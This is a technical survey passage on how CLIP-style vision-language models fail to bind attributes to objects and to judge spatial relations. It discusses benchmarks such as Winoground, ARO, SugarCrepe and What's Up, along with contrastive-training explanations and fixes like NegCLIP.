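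Models trained in other ways show less of this bias. OFA, which learned only by writing out answers word by word, named the right colour 85.5% of the time and the other object's colour 7.8% of the time. However, OFA differs from CLIP in much more than its training objective. Yamada and colleagues score the bias at 0.5 when a model picks the two colours equally often and at 1 when it always picks the wrong one. CLIP scores 0.96 and OFA 0.11. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) uses the same scale multiplied by 100 and reports 71.4 for image generators that researchers had turned into classifiers, so models that generate images can show the bias too.

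### Swapped captions for real photographs

Scenes of two objects on a plain background are easy to control but unlike most of CLIP's training data. Three benchmarks extend the test to photographs and build their wrong captions in different ways.

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, had four experts write pairs of captions with exactly the same words in a different order, and find a photograph for each. In one pair, the first caption puts a tree in a shopping cart and the second puts the cart in the tree. The benchmark has 400 such examples, each with two captions and two images, and three ways to score them:

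- The text score counts an example as correct if the model picks the right caption for both images.
- The image score counts it as correct if the model picks the right image for both captions.
- The group score requires both.

A model that assigns scores at random passes each of the first two tests a quarter of the time. It passes the third a sixth of the time, because that test requires both correct pairings to outscore both wrong ones.

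| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

Captions with the same words have similar embeddings, so the image that scores higher with one caption tends to score higher with the other. A model that picks the same image for both captions always fails the example, while one that guesses at random for each caption sometimes passes. An image score far below chance therefore does not mean that CLIP understands the captions and then picks the wrong image.

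The text score is slightly above chance, but part of that margin comes from examples that have little to do with binding. In 26 examples, the new word order changes what the words mean, as when "a fire truck" becomes "a truck fire". CLIP's text score is 81% on these and 27% on the other 374. CLIP passed the group test on only two of the 108 examples that make two statements, such as "left is blue and right is red".

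Winoground also mixes several kinds of test, swapping verbs, objects and prepositions as well as attributes. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites earlier work that found that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. A low score therefore cannot be attributed to poor binding alone.

ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), the benchmark of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, isolates attributes better. Its attribution part has 28,748 items, each with one photograph and two captions. The wrong caption swaps the attributes of two objects. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.6% accuracy for a large CLIP model, and Koishigarina and colleagues report 63% for a smaller one, where chance is 50%. The third benchmark, SugarCrepe, arose from a criticism of ARO and similar benchmarks.

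### Wrong captions that give themselves away

Many word-swapped captions are ungrammatical or describe impossible scenes, such as the grass eating the horse. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters using two text-only models: Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a model that checks grammar. Each model chose the caption it rated higher. On nine of ten tasks from three benchmarks, including ARO, at least one of them beat the best of 17 CLIP-style models.

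A high score on these tasks is therefore no evidence of binding. A low score still counts against a model, perhaps more so, because the model missed the right caption even though the wording alone was often enough to identify it. Winoground avoids this problem because each caption is right for one image in a pair and wrong for the other. A model that ignores the images picks the same caption for both and gets a text score of zero.

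SugarCrepe keeps the simpler format of one photograph and two captions but removes the two shortcuts. Hsieh and colleagues started from human-written captions of photographs and told ChatGPT to write wrong ones that were sensible and grammatical. For example, where an older method had turned a woman behind a fence into a fence behind a woman, ChatGPT wrote of an elephant standing behind a fence and looking at a woman. The researchers then checked by hand that each wrong caption was false for its photograph.

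In the last step, the researchers balanced the remaining items. They measured how much more plausible and how much more grammatical each right caption was than the wrong one, then dropped items until every advantage for a right caption was matched by an advantage for the wrong caption in another item. On the final set of 7,512 items, the two text-only models score 49% to 50%.

These shortcuts clearly matter. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions with swapped words, scored 94% on swaps made by the older method but only 75% on SugarCrepe's.

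In the table, "replaced" means that the wrong caption contains a new object or attribute, as in a test of concept recognition. "Swapped" means that two objects or two attributes have changed places. The SigLIP figures come from *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), and the others from Hsieh and colleagues.

| Model | Object replaced | Attribute replaced | Objects swapped | Attributes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
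| CLIP B/32 | 90.9% | 80.1% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| CLIP L/14 | 94.1% | 79.2% | 60.2% | 62.3% |
| OpenCLIP H/14 | 96.5% | 84.8% | 67.5% | 73.1% |
| OpenCLIP bigG/14 | 96.7% | 88.1% | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 95.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 71.5% |
| People | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The contrast seen with the coloured shapes appears again, with CLIP L/14 detecting a wrong object 94% of the time but a swapped attribute only 62% of the time. Later models score higher on swapped attributes, up to 75% for the largest OpenCLIP model, and models that classify ImageNet photographs better also tend to do better here. Size alone does not explain the gains, since OpenAI's smallest CLIP model scores 68.5% on swapped attributes and beats the much larger L/14. More recently, *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) compared 14 models on 4,757 SugarCrepe items and also found the lowest accuracy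 on the two kinds of swap.

These scores are low but clearly better than chance. On the 666 swapped-attribute items, random guessing would rarely score more than four points away from 50%. It is less certain why CLIP does better on photographs than on rendered scenes. One object in a photograph is often larger or more central than the other, which may help because CLIP can already tell an object's colour from its background's. Some pairings of attribute and object may also be common enough for CLIP to have learned them as units. Neither would help with a cube and a sphere of similar size in arbitrary colours. The rendered shapes are therefore a stricter test of binding, while the photographs better show how often it fails in ordinary use.

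SugarCrepe also has shortcuts. Song and colleagues point out that some of its wrong captions are longer than the right ones because they add a phrase. Only 35 of those pairs have captions of equal length, so a model gains accuracy just by preferring the shorter caption. This affects the average over all seven kinds of wrong caption but matters little for swaps, which keep the same content words. The swap scores are therefore better evidence about binding than the overall SugarCrepe score that papers often report.

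### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Even a balanced set of swapped captions can miss some false successes. Suppose a model learns during fine-tuning that a caption with rearranged words is usually wrong. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, it will correctly reject "a blue cube and a red sphere". But it may also mark down "a blue sphere and a red cube", which is just as true as the original caption. If a test only changes captions to make them false, this model will appear to bind colours to shapes.

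Later benchmarks therefore add hard positives, which are captions that differ in wording from the original but still fit the picture. SugarCrepe++ gives each photograph two correct captions and one wrong one. If both correct captions have to outscore the wrong one, random guessing succeeds a third of the time, and a preference for familiar wording doesn't help a model with the second caption. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) used hard positives to test models fine-tuned on hard negatives. It found that this training makes models behave in ways that cast doubt on whether they understand the concepts involved. When a caption describes two coloured objects, naming them in the opposite order, each with its own colour, should not change the score, but exchanging their colours should lower it. A model's success on swapped captions can count as binding only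 if it meets both conditions.

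## Telling where one object is relative to another

A spatial relation, unlike a colour, involves two objects, and their order matters. Swapping the objects in a true caption makes it false, and so does replacing "left" with "right", but doing both keeps it true. A model therefore has to locate both objects and compare their positions in the direction the caption gives.

Whether one object is to the left of another depends on the frame of reference, the viewpoint from which left and right are judged. When people face the camera, their own left is on the viewer's right. Similarly, "in front of" can mean nearer to the camera or on the side that another object faces. Cubes and spheres have no front, so only the viewer's frame makes sense for them, and using the wrong frame can't explain why a model fails on spatial relations between coloured shapes.

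### Coloured shapes with one word changed

Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *ReCLIP*, wanted CLIP to find the object that a phrase such as "a cat to the left of a dog" refers to. They first tested whether CLIP could handle four relations (left, right, front and behind), using rendered scenes in the style of CLEVR. In one version of the test, CLIP chose between two captions for the same picture, such as "a yellow cube is in front of a blue cube" and "a yellow cube is behind a blue cube". In the other, it chose between two pictures for the same caption.

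Each version had a control that did not test relations. The correct caption listed the objects in the scene, such as "a blue cube and a yellow cube", and the wrong one replaced an object with one that was not there, as in "a blue cube and a yellow sphere". A model can pass this control by recognising concepts alone. Chance accuracy is 50% in every test.

| CLIP model | Two captions, relation | Two captions, control | Two pictures, relation | Two pictures, control |
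|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | 43.4% | 89.8% | 48.9% | 97.4% |
| RN50x16 | 51.2% | 89.8% | 50.2% | 96.5% |
| RN50x64 | 47.8% | 94.6% | 51.5% | 97.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 48.5% | 95.3% | 48.9% | 96.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.5% | 92.5% | 50.2% | 96.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 52.9% | 96.3% | 50.7% | 94.3% |

The tests with two captions have 295 examples each, and those with two pictures have 227. With so few examples, random guessing would often score five or six points above or below 50%. Only one of the twelve scores, 43.4%, falls slightly outside that range, which is unremarkable. The control rules out the simplest explanation for these scores, that CLIP can't recognise the rendered objects.

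Subramanian and colleagues ran the same tests on ALBEF, which has separate image and text encoders like CLIP's but adds a third transformer that processes their outputs together. Scores from this third transformer were 49.8% and 53.7% on relations and above 90% on the controls. Combining the image and the caption before scoring them is therefore not enough by itself to judge relations reliably. The researchers instead handled relations with a simple rule that compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects.

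### How an untrained model can score zero

*ReCLIP* changed only the relation word, while the relational part of the benchmark in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* also changes the order of the objects. Each picture shows two different shapes, and the captions leave out the colours. If the correct caption is "cylinder in front of cube", one wrong caption swaps the shapes, one reverses the relation, and the other two each replace one shape with a sphere. As in the two-object colour test, the baselines are 20% for random guessing and about 33% for a model that recognises the shapes but guesses the arrangement.

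The three shapes and four relations make 24 captions, 20 of which are for training. The validation pictures all show a cube in front of a sphere, and the generalisation pictures all show a cylinder in front of a cube.

| Model | Training arrangements | Validation arrangement | Generalisation arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 26.8% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 49.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
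| CLIP with retrained shape and relation words | 30.4% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Sum of learned word vectors | 25.4% | 26.0% | 25.5% |

Frozen CLIP got none of the 20,000 generalisation examples right, while random guessing would have got about 4,000. This can't be overfitting, because the model wasn't trained on the benchmark. Half of its errors swapped the shapes, half reversed the relation, and none involved a sphere.

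A fixed preference for one caption would produce exactly this result. Two captions are true of every picture in this group, and the benchmark uses either as the correct one:

| Correct caption | Wrong caption with the shapes exchanged | Wrong caption with the relation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| "cylinder in front of cube" | "cube in front of cylinder" | "cylinder behind cube" |
| "cube behind cylinder" | "cylinder behind cube" | "cube in front of cylinder" |

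The same two wrong captions appear in both rows, but in opposite columns. Suppose CLIP always scores "cube in front of cylinder" highest, whatever the picture shows, and so is wrong every time. The error counts as an exchange of shapes when the correct caption is "cylinder in front of cube", and as a reversed relation when it is "cube behind cylinder". If each of these is correct for half of the examples, the two kinds of error will be equally common. The study reports 50.00% for each. It does not report which captions CLIP chose, but two unrelated kinds of mistake would be unlikely to balance so exactly.

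A model that ignores the arrangement can score far below chance on one group of pictures and far above it on another, so the 0.0% doesn't mean that CLIP detects the arrangement and then picks its opposite. On pictures with the cube in front, which belong to the training group, the same preference would be correct for at least half of the examples.

The model that adds up word vectors fails differently because it gives "cylinder in front of cube" and "cube in front of cylinder" the same embedding. Even when it picks the right relation, it has to guess between two tied captions. If it picks the right relation half the time, it will be correct on a quarter of the examples, exchange the shapes on another quarter and reverse the relation on half. A third of its errors would then exchange the shapes and two thirds would reverse the relation, which is close to the 34% and 66% the study found. If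 frozen CLIP had such ties, it would sometimes have been right, so its text encoder must give the two word orders different embeddings, even though the picture does not determine which scores higher.

Fine-tuning helped less than it had with colours. It raised accuracy on the training arrangements to 49.6%, compared with 86.9% on the training pairs in the two-object colour test. Accuracy on the other arrangements was zero, probably because of the bias towards familiar captions seen earlier. Both captions that misstated the arrangement had been correct answers during training, but the right caption never had.

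### Photographs in which only one object moves

Photographs from the web rarely show the same two objects in different arrangements. Mugs, for example, are usually on tables and seldom under them. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, therefore took their own photographs for a benchmark called What's Up, which has 820 images in 205 sets of four. They used a tripod, kept the lighting nearly constant and moved only one object between the photographs in a set. In about half of the sets, that object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table, chair or armchair. In the others, it is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another object on a black tabletop.

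For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the relation, so chance is 25%. People got all 100 sampled examples right. The left side of a chair, from the point of view of someone sitting in it, can differ from the viewer's left, but such cases evidently didn't confuse them. The smaller CLIP model tested, B/32, scored 31.0%, and the larger L/14 scored 26.1%. The best of the 18 models, a version of BLIP fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures, scored 47.8%.

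The sets also allow a stricter score, which counts a pair of opposite photographs, such as left and right, only if the model gets both correct. Chance on this score is 6.3%.

| Model | Furniture, single photographs | Furniture, opposite pairs | Tabletop, single photographs | Tabletop, opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 30.3% | 0.5% | 31.6% | 1.0% |
| CLIP L/14 | 26.5% | 1.0% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
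| NegCLIP | 32.5% | 5.3% | 36.3% | 2.0% |
| XVLM, 16M version | 50.7% | 31.1% | 33.1% | 10.8% |
| BLIP for questions | 57.8% | 44.2% | 37.7% | 21.1% |

CLIP B/32 was correct on about 30% of single furniture photographs. If its successes had been independent, it would have got both photographs correct in about 9% of pairs, but it did so in only 0.5%. A fixed preference explains this too. A model that always picks "left" is correct on every "left" photograph and wrong on every "right" one, so it never gets both. When Kamath and colleagues inspected the errors, they found that some models gave the same one or two relations for every picture.

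When the researchers recoloured 25 of the objects in red, yellow, green and blue, four CLIP-style models chose the right one of four colour captions every time, so the photographs themselves are not the obstacle. The relations are not hard for every kind of model, either. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) reports that a vision-language model that answers in words got 95.6% of yes-or-no questions about What's Up photographs right, where guessing would give 50%.

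The wording of the caption makes some difference for depth. On the tabletop photographs, two OpenCLIP models were right 52% of the time (chance was 50%) when the captions used "behind" and 67% of the time when they used "in the background". Kamath and colleagues conclude that some spatial information may be present but hard to access with the usual word. The models may also have learned "background" as a description of how an object looks, such as small or partly hidden, instead of as a relation between two objects. The researchers found no other word that improved accuracy in this way.

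### Why left and right are harder than on and under

Most relations have a usual direction. For example, cows stand on grass, but grass is hardly ever on a cow. A model that has learned this can choose the right caption without comparing the objects' positions. Left and right have no usual direction, since any object can be on either side of any other. In *What's left can't be right*, Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023) argue that left and right are therefore the only fair test of position in the relations part of ARO, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' benchmark of swapped captions.

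On the benchmark's 15,482 items about left and right, CLIP scored 49% and the best existing model 52%. NegCLIP, which was fine-tuned on swapped captions, improved on CLIP for every spatial relation except left and right. Larger models and more data didn't help. Across four OpenCLIP models, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 62.9% to 78.0%, while accuracy on left and right went from 50.5% to 50.0%. Some of the benchmark's captions are unclear even to people, such as one that places a wall to the right of an elephant, but the results on coloured shapes and What's Up show that unclear captions aren't the main reason for the failure.

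Mostajabdaveh and Zhou compared left/right relations with on/under relations using the furniture photographs from What's Up. They scored the two opposite photographs against the same caption, so neither could gain an advantage from a more plausible caption. The ten encoders they tested averaged 50.2% for "left" and "right". For "on" and "under", the encoders' scores ranged from 50.5% to 72.8%, so some of them do respond to a difference between the pictures.

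But position may not explain this. An object on a table rests on a surface in plain view, while one under it stands on the floor among the table legs, so the two photographs differ in more than height. The researchers point out that "on" and "under" involve expectations about support and gravity. They also tested "above" and "below" on everyday photographs from the COCO collection, comparing the centres of the boxes around two objects to decide which was higher. Accuracy was 49.7% to 52.7%, no better than the 51.0% to 52.7% for left and right. The apparent skill with "on" and "under" therefore does not extend to vertical position in general.

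### Separating a preference from an answer

These results suggest that any test of relations should include a text-only baseline, like those Hsieh and colleagues used for SugarCrepe. Kamath and colleagues report that GPT-1, an early language model, scored 27 points above chance on the spatial questions of another benchmark, VALSE. What's Up includes every relation equally often for every pair of objects, so a text-only model scores at chance, which is 25%.

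The other check is to score the same caption against two pictures. Suppose that a model responds weakly to position, but also gives "left" captions a bonus on every picture:

| | Mug on the left | Mug on the right |
|---|---|---|
| "a mug to the left of a table" | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| "a mug to the right of a table" | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Suppose a model gives a caption a slightly higher match score when it states the correct position, but also gives the "left" caption a larger bonus with every picture. If the model has to choose a caption for each of two pictures, one showing the object on the left and the other on the right, it picks "left" both times and gets 50%. If it has to choose a picture for each caption, it is right both times, because the bonus raises both pictures' scores equally. A caption-choice test can therefore miss position information that affects the match scores.

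Averaging accuracy over two opposite relations can make a model that can't distinguish them look slightly better than chance. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found cases in which an encoder was right on 99% of examples of one relation and 7% of examples of its opposite. The average is 53%, although the encoder gave nearly the same answer every time. Reporting accuracy separately for each relation reveals this bias.

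Kamath and colleagues estimated each caption's bonus as its average score over a large set of unrelated photographs, then subtracted it. On the furniture photographs, this raised CLIP B/32's accuracy on opposite pairs from 0.5% to 8.7%, a little above the 6.3% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on single photographs stayed at about 30%. The caption preference thus explains the scores far below chance, but correcting for it does not show that the model can tell the relations apart.

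Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose a scoring rule with the same aim. For two pictures and two captions, they add up the scores of the two correct pairings and compare the total with that of the two wrong ones:

$$s_{11}+s_{22}>s_{12}+s_{21}.$$

In the example with the mug, the totals are 0.50 and 0.48, so the model passes. Any bonus for a caption or a picture appears once in each total, so it cancels. With this rule, CLIP B/16's score on Winoground rises from 7.25% to 60%, but chance also rises, from 16.7% to 50%. On ColorSwap, where the captions swap colours between objects, its score rises from 12% to 78%. That is well above chance, so CLIP's scores carry more information about colour binding than its separate choices suggest. The rule relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two pictures, information an image search engine doesn't have.

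Relations do not benefit as reliably. Zhu and colleagues rearranged What's Up into four sets of this two-by-two kind, then trained models further on their own most confident matches. In one case, the further training raised accuracy by 135% of its starting value. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so matching alone must have been right at most 43% of the time in that case, below the 50% expected from guessing.

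Comparing two pictures against the same caption removes a model's bias towards certain captions, but the model may also tend to score one of the pictures higher. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested this by comparing photographs with their own flipped copies. When the copies were upside down, CLIP B/16 seemed to choose correctly 68.9% of the time. But with the opposite caption, it still scored the original higher 66.0% of the time, probably because upside-down photographs look strange. For left and right, one SigLIP 2 model scored the original higher than its mirror image in 35.0% of cases with either caption. After the researchers corrected for these biases, none of the ten encoders differed reliably from 50% on left and right.

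### Comparing CLIP with a joint encoder and an image generator

CLIP's failures could come from having two separate encoders, or from training only to match pictures with captions. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with two models that differ in these respects. ViLT processes image and text together in one transformer. Diffusion Classifier uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned to remove noise from pictures guided by a caption. To classify a picture, it adds noise, has the generator predict that noise once for each possible caption, and picks the caption that gives the smallest error.

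The researchers added cones to the earlier benchmark of coloured shapes. For relations, they kept only left and right, because even people often found it hard to tell which shape was further forward. They tested each model frozen and after fine-tuning on 20 to 40 pictures of each training combination. The table gives accuracy on held-out combinations. The wrong answers in the easy relation test are two other held-out captions, while those in the hard test include a caption with the shapes exchanged and one with the relation reversed.

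| Model | One object | Two objects, colour binding | Relation, easy | Relation, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frozen | 87.4% | 34.3% | 68.0% | 25.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 23.4% | 94.1% | 34.8% |
| ViLT, frozen | 44.9% | 29.1% | 64.7% | 26.5% |
| ViLT, fine-tuned | 77.2% | 83.5% | 65.0% | 25.5% |
| Diffusion Classifier, frozen | 60.0% | 39.3% | 65.3% | 24.5% |
| Diffusion Classifier, fine-tuned | 99.5% | 73.0% | 87.2% | 38.3% |
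| Chance | 3% | 20% | 33% | 20% |

Fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy fell from 94.1% on the easy test to 34.8% on the hard one, which shows how much the choice of wrong captions matters. Recognising the shapes is often enough to pass the easy test. In the hard test it still leaves three possible captions, so guessing among them gives about 33%, and no model did much better than that. CLIP's score on the hard test also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points over three training runs.

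Unlike in the earlier benchmark, frozen CLIP also made many mistakes about the shapes. In the hard test, it chose one of the two random captions for 29.5% of the held-out pictures. The earlier finding that CLIP never named a wrong shape came from pictures of only one pair of shapes, so it doesn't show that CLIP always recognises the objects in a relation.

Fine-tuned ViLT joined colours to shapes correctly 83.5% of the time but was close to chance on relations. The colour task had 7,440 training pictures and the relation task only 440, so these scores don't establish that relations are harder for ViLT than colour binding. ViLT also scored just 22.5% on new pictures of the relations it had trained on, so it had barely learned the task. Its failure on held-out relations is therefore weak evidence of how well it generalises.

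After fine-tuning on relations, Stable Diffusion was given two captions about a cylinder and a cone, one for each order. It drew the cylinder on the left both times. The training pictures had shown these two shapes only in that arrangement.

Pearson and colleagues then examined CLIP's embeddings with t-SNE, which plots similar vectors close together in two dimensions. The captions formed groups of four, each with the same two shapes. The closest neighbours of "cube left sphere" were "sphere left cube", "cube right sphere" and "sphere right cube", and only the last has the same meaning. Fine-tuning separated the two meanings in one group but not in most others. The picture embeddings mostly clustered by arrangement, although opposite arrangements were often near each other. The researchers suggest that the similarity of the left and right captions contributes to CLIP's errors.

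Hoehing and colleagues found that captions differing only in "left" and "right" had an average cosine similarity of 0.989 in CLIP, compared with 0.790 for pairs of random nouns. When the vectors are scaled to length one, the left and right captions are a little less than a quarter as far apart as the nouns. However, this comparison exaggerates the problem, because the captions share nearly all their words and the nouns share none.

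CLIP can still choose correctly between two captions whose embeddings are close together, because the choice depends on the direction in which they differ, not on how far apart they are. A larger distance doesn't guarantee success either. Hoehing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pairs of composite pictures in which two objects had swapped places. The similarity between "left" and "right" captions fell to 0.59, but accuracy on left and right in ARO rose only from 49% to between 56% and 57%.

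## Why contrastive training seldom requires binding or relations

The contrastive loss compares each caption only with the others in its batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness at binding and relations to this limited comparison. If no other caption in the batch arranges the same concepts differently, the model can identify the right caption from its concepts alone, and learning to bind them would barely lower the loss.

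### A batch in a small world

Suppose every picture shows two objects that differ in both shape and colour, with three possible shapes and eight possible colours, and every caption names both objects and their colours. There are 3 pairs of shapes and 8 × 7 = 56 ways to colour each pair, which makes 168 scenes. Each scene has exactly one colour-swapped twin. For example, the twin of a red cube and a blue sphere is a blue cube and a red sphere. A bag of concepts is enough to distinguish a scene from every other scene except its twin.

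In a batch of 16 random pairs, the chance that at least one of the other 15 is a given scene's twin is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{167}{168}\right)^{15}\approx 8.6\%.$$

The rest of the time, binding doesn't help the model find that scene's caption. A model that gives every caption the same score has a loss of log 16, or about 2.77. A model that recognises every concept with full confidence but can't bind has an average loss of about 0.12. Perfect binding would lower this to about 0.06, and the remaining loss comes from batches that contain the same scene twice. Recognising concepts therefore achieves about 98% of the possible reduction in loss.

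In this small world, larger batches would solve the problem, since a batch of 1,024 contains the twin 99.8% of the time. But the number of possible scenes grows much faster than batch size can. With 1,000 kinds of object and 100 attributes, there are nearly 5 billion scenes of two different objects with different attributes. At CLIP's batch size of 32,768, a given scene's twin would appear in only about one in 150,000 batches. This is a rough estimate, because real captions are not spread evenly over all combinations.

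Lo proves a general version of the argument for a simplified loss with one wrong caption at a time. If nothing limits what the model can compute, the best possible model does bind. But Lo calls its advantage over a model that ignores pairings a "sliver". When only a small share of wrong captions are swaps, the advantage is proportional to that share. The penalty for binding backwards, by scoring every caption as if its attributes were swapped, is also small. Small imperfections in training could therefore push a model below chance.

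### Searching with shuffled captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how much real captions depend on word order by shuffling the words of the captions in two photograph collections, then using CLIP to search the collections. The table shows how often CLIP ranked one of a photograph's own captions first.

| Captions | COCO, 5,000 photographs | Flickr30k, 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 78.4% |
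| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0% | 69.0% |
| All words shuffled | 34.1% | 58.7% |
| Chance | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Shuffling all the words reduced CLIP's correct answers on COCO by about a third, so the researchers are too generous when they describe these losses as marginal. But shuffling only the nouns and adjectives, which is enough to destroy the binding, reduced correct answers by just a sixth, and some of that loss may come from the odd wording. CLIP still found the right caption for 28.4% of the COCO photographs after the researchers cut each one into nine pieces and rearranged them.

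This experiment tests an already trained model, so it supports the account of training only indirectly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also cite a more direct experiment, in which Tejankar and colleagues trained contrastive models on bags of words instead of captions. These models classified images almost as well as models trained on captions.

### Adding the missing captions

If batches lack swapped captions, an obvious remedy is to add them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with NegCLIP. For each caption, a program exchanges two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or longer phrases, so that "the horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes "the zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". The altered captions join the batch as wrong answers. If yⱼ⁻ is the embedding of the altered version of caption j, the model's probability for the right caption becomes

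$$\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j^-}}.$$

In the small world, every batch would now include the caption of each scene's twin. A bag of concepts scores the two captions equally, so it could never give the correct one a probability above one half, and the part of the loss that matches pictures to captions could never fall below log 2, about 0.69. The part that matches captions to pictures stays the same, because no picture belongs to an altered caption. To make that part harder too, the researchers added photographs similar to those already in the batch.

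They fine-tuned CLIP B/32 on COCO for five epochs with batches of 1,024. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on COCO without the added captions and photographs. In the table's word-order tests, the model has to pick the original caption over four shuffled versions of it.

| Test | Chance | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50% | 59% | 63% | 81% |
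| ARO, attributes | 50% | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 50% | 91% |

The control is some of the best evidence for the batch argument. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on detailed captions improved CLIP's search on COCO, raising the share of photographs whose top-ranked caption was correct from 50% to 59%, but made the model worse at recognising a caption's original word order.

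NegCLIP's own gains are harder to interpret because its accuracy on relations rose most where the wording alone is enough to pick the correct caption. On "wearing", accuracy rose from 47% to 99%, but a model can reject, without seeing the image, a caption in which a shirt wears a person. On left and right, where the wording doesn't help, accuracy stayed at 50%. Left and right make up nearly two-thirds of the items, but they have little effect on the 81% average because it counts every relation equally.

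NegCLIP did worse than CLIP on some spatial relations. Accuracy rose from 52% to 86% for "on" but fell from 64% to 43% for "under". It rose from 54% to 75% for "in front of" but fell from 56% to 29% for "behind". This could happen if NegCLIP scores captions higher when they name a certain kind of object first, such as the smaller one. Given an image of a cup on a table, it would then correctly choose "the cup is on the table" over "the table is on the cup", but wrongly choose "the cup is under the table" over "the table is under the cup".

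On SugarCrepe, whose wrong captions are harder to spot from their wording, much of NegCLIP's gain over CLIP came from fine-tuning on COCO rather than from training with swapped captions. Hsieh and colleagues report that CLIP scored 63.3% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, compared with 70.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 75.3% for NegCLIP. Ordinary fine-tuning may have helped so much because SugarCrepe also uses COCO captions. They also trained a version with negated captions instead of swapped ones. It rejected 99.5% of negated captions on the older kind of test but did no better on swaps than the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

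Such narrow gains could come from learning to reject any reworded caption, since every altered caption in NegCLIP's training is false. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* tested for this on ARO's attribute items by adding a true caption that names the two objects in the opposite order.

| Model | Original caption beats the swap | Both true captions beat the swap | Only one true caption beats the swap |
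|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 60.5% | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| NegCLIP | 70.9% | 56.7% | 26.4% |
| Chance | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

NegCLIP's score falls by 14 points when both true captions must score higher than the false one, but the score for random guessing falls by nearly 17, so the drop alone is not evidence of a shortcut. The last column gives stronger evidence, since NegCLIP treats two captions with the same meaning differently more often than CLIP does. NegCLIP still beats CLIP by seven points on the stricter test, so it probably learned some binding as well. The researchers' own model scored 61.1% on that test when trained on both true and false alterations, and 60.5% when trained on false ones alone.

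Training with swapped captions can also harm a model's other abilities. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75% to 72%, but *No Hard Negatives Required* reports a fall from 63.3% to 55.7%. The starting scores differ too much for the two tests to have used the same method. Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026) report in *Concrete Jungle* that changing concrete words in a caption, which name things people can see or touch, gives a stronger training signal than changing abstract ones.

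### What captions have to mention

A batch can contain swapped captions only if captions mention the attributes to be swapped. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, therefore varied the training data instead of the loss. They built MADMAN, an artificial dataset of pictures showing one or two handwritten digits on a grid of nine cells. Each digit has one of seven colours and also varies in size, rotation, thickness, swelling and fracture (breaks in its strokes), for 504 possible appearances. The captions put each digit's attributes before it, as in "small red 3 and large blue 5".

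The researchers controlled four properties of the data. One is saliency bias, the tendency of people to describe whichever object stands out most. In MADMAN, a salient digit always sits in the central cell, and the caption always mentions it first. The researchers examined 100 image-text pairs from Conceptual 12M, a collection of images and captions from the web, to find a realistic value for each property. They also looked for the values that were best for binding. The last column of the table gives colour-binding accuracy when one property has its realistic value and the other three have the values best for binding.

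| Property | Realistic value | Favourable value | Colour binding with only this property realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with two objects | 95% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Captions of such pictures that mention both | 60% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Attributes per object in the caption | 0.57 | 3.5 | 51.4% |
| Pictures with a salient object | 90% | 0% | 55.7% |

For each version of the data, the researchers trained small CLIP models from scratch, with six layers in each encoder. Each test picture showed two digits, and the model chose between the true caption and one that swapped a single attribute between the digits, so chance accuracy was 50%. The researchers counted only cases in which the model recognised that attribute on both digits, so that failures of recognition would not be counted as failures of binding.

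| Training | Batch size | Embedding size | Colour | Size | Rotation | Fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic data | 16 | 32 | 50.5% | 54.5% | 50.9% | 52.3% |
| Realistic data, larger batch and model | 256 | 256 | 54.7% | 65.5% | 74.0% | 50.1% |
| Realistic data with swapped captions | 16 | 32 | 77.1% | 75.7% | 74.8% | 54.8% |
| Favourable data | 16 | 32 | 94.7% | 91.3% | 92.4% | 61.9% |
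| Favourable data, larger batch and model | 256 | 256 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |

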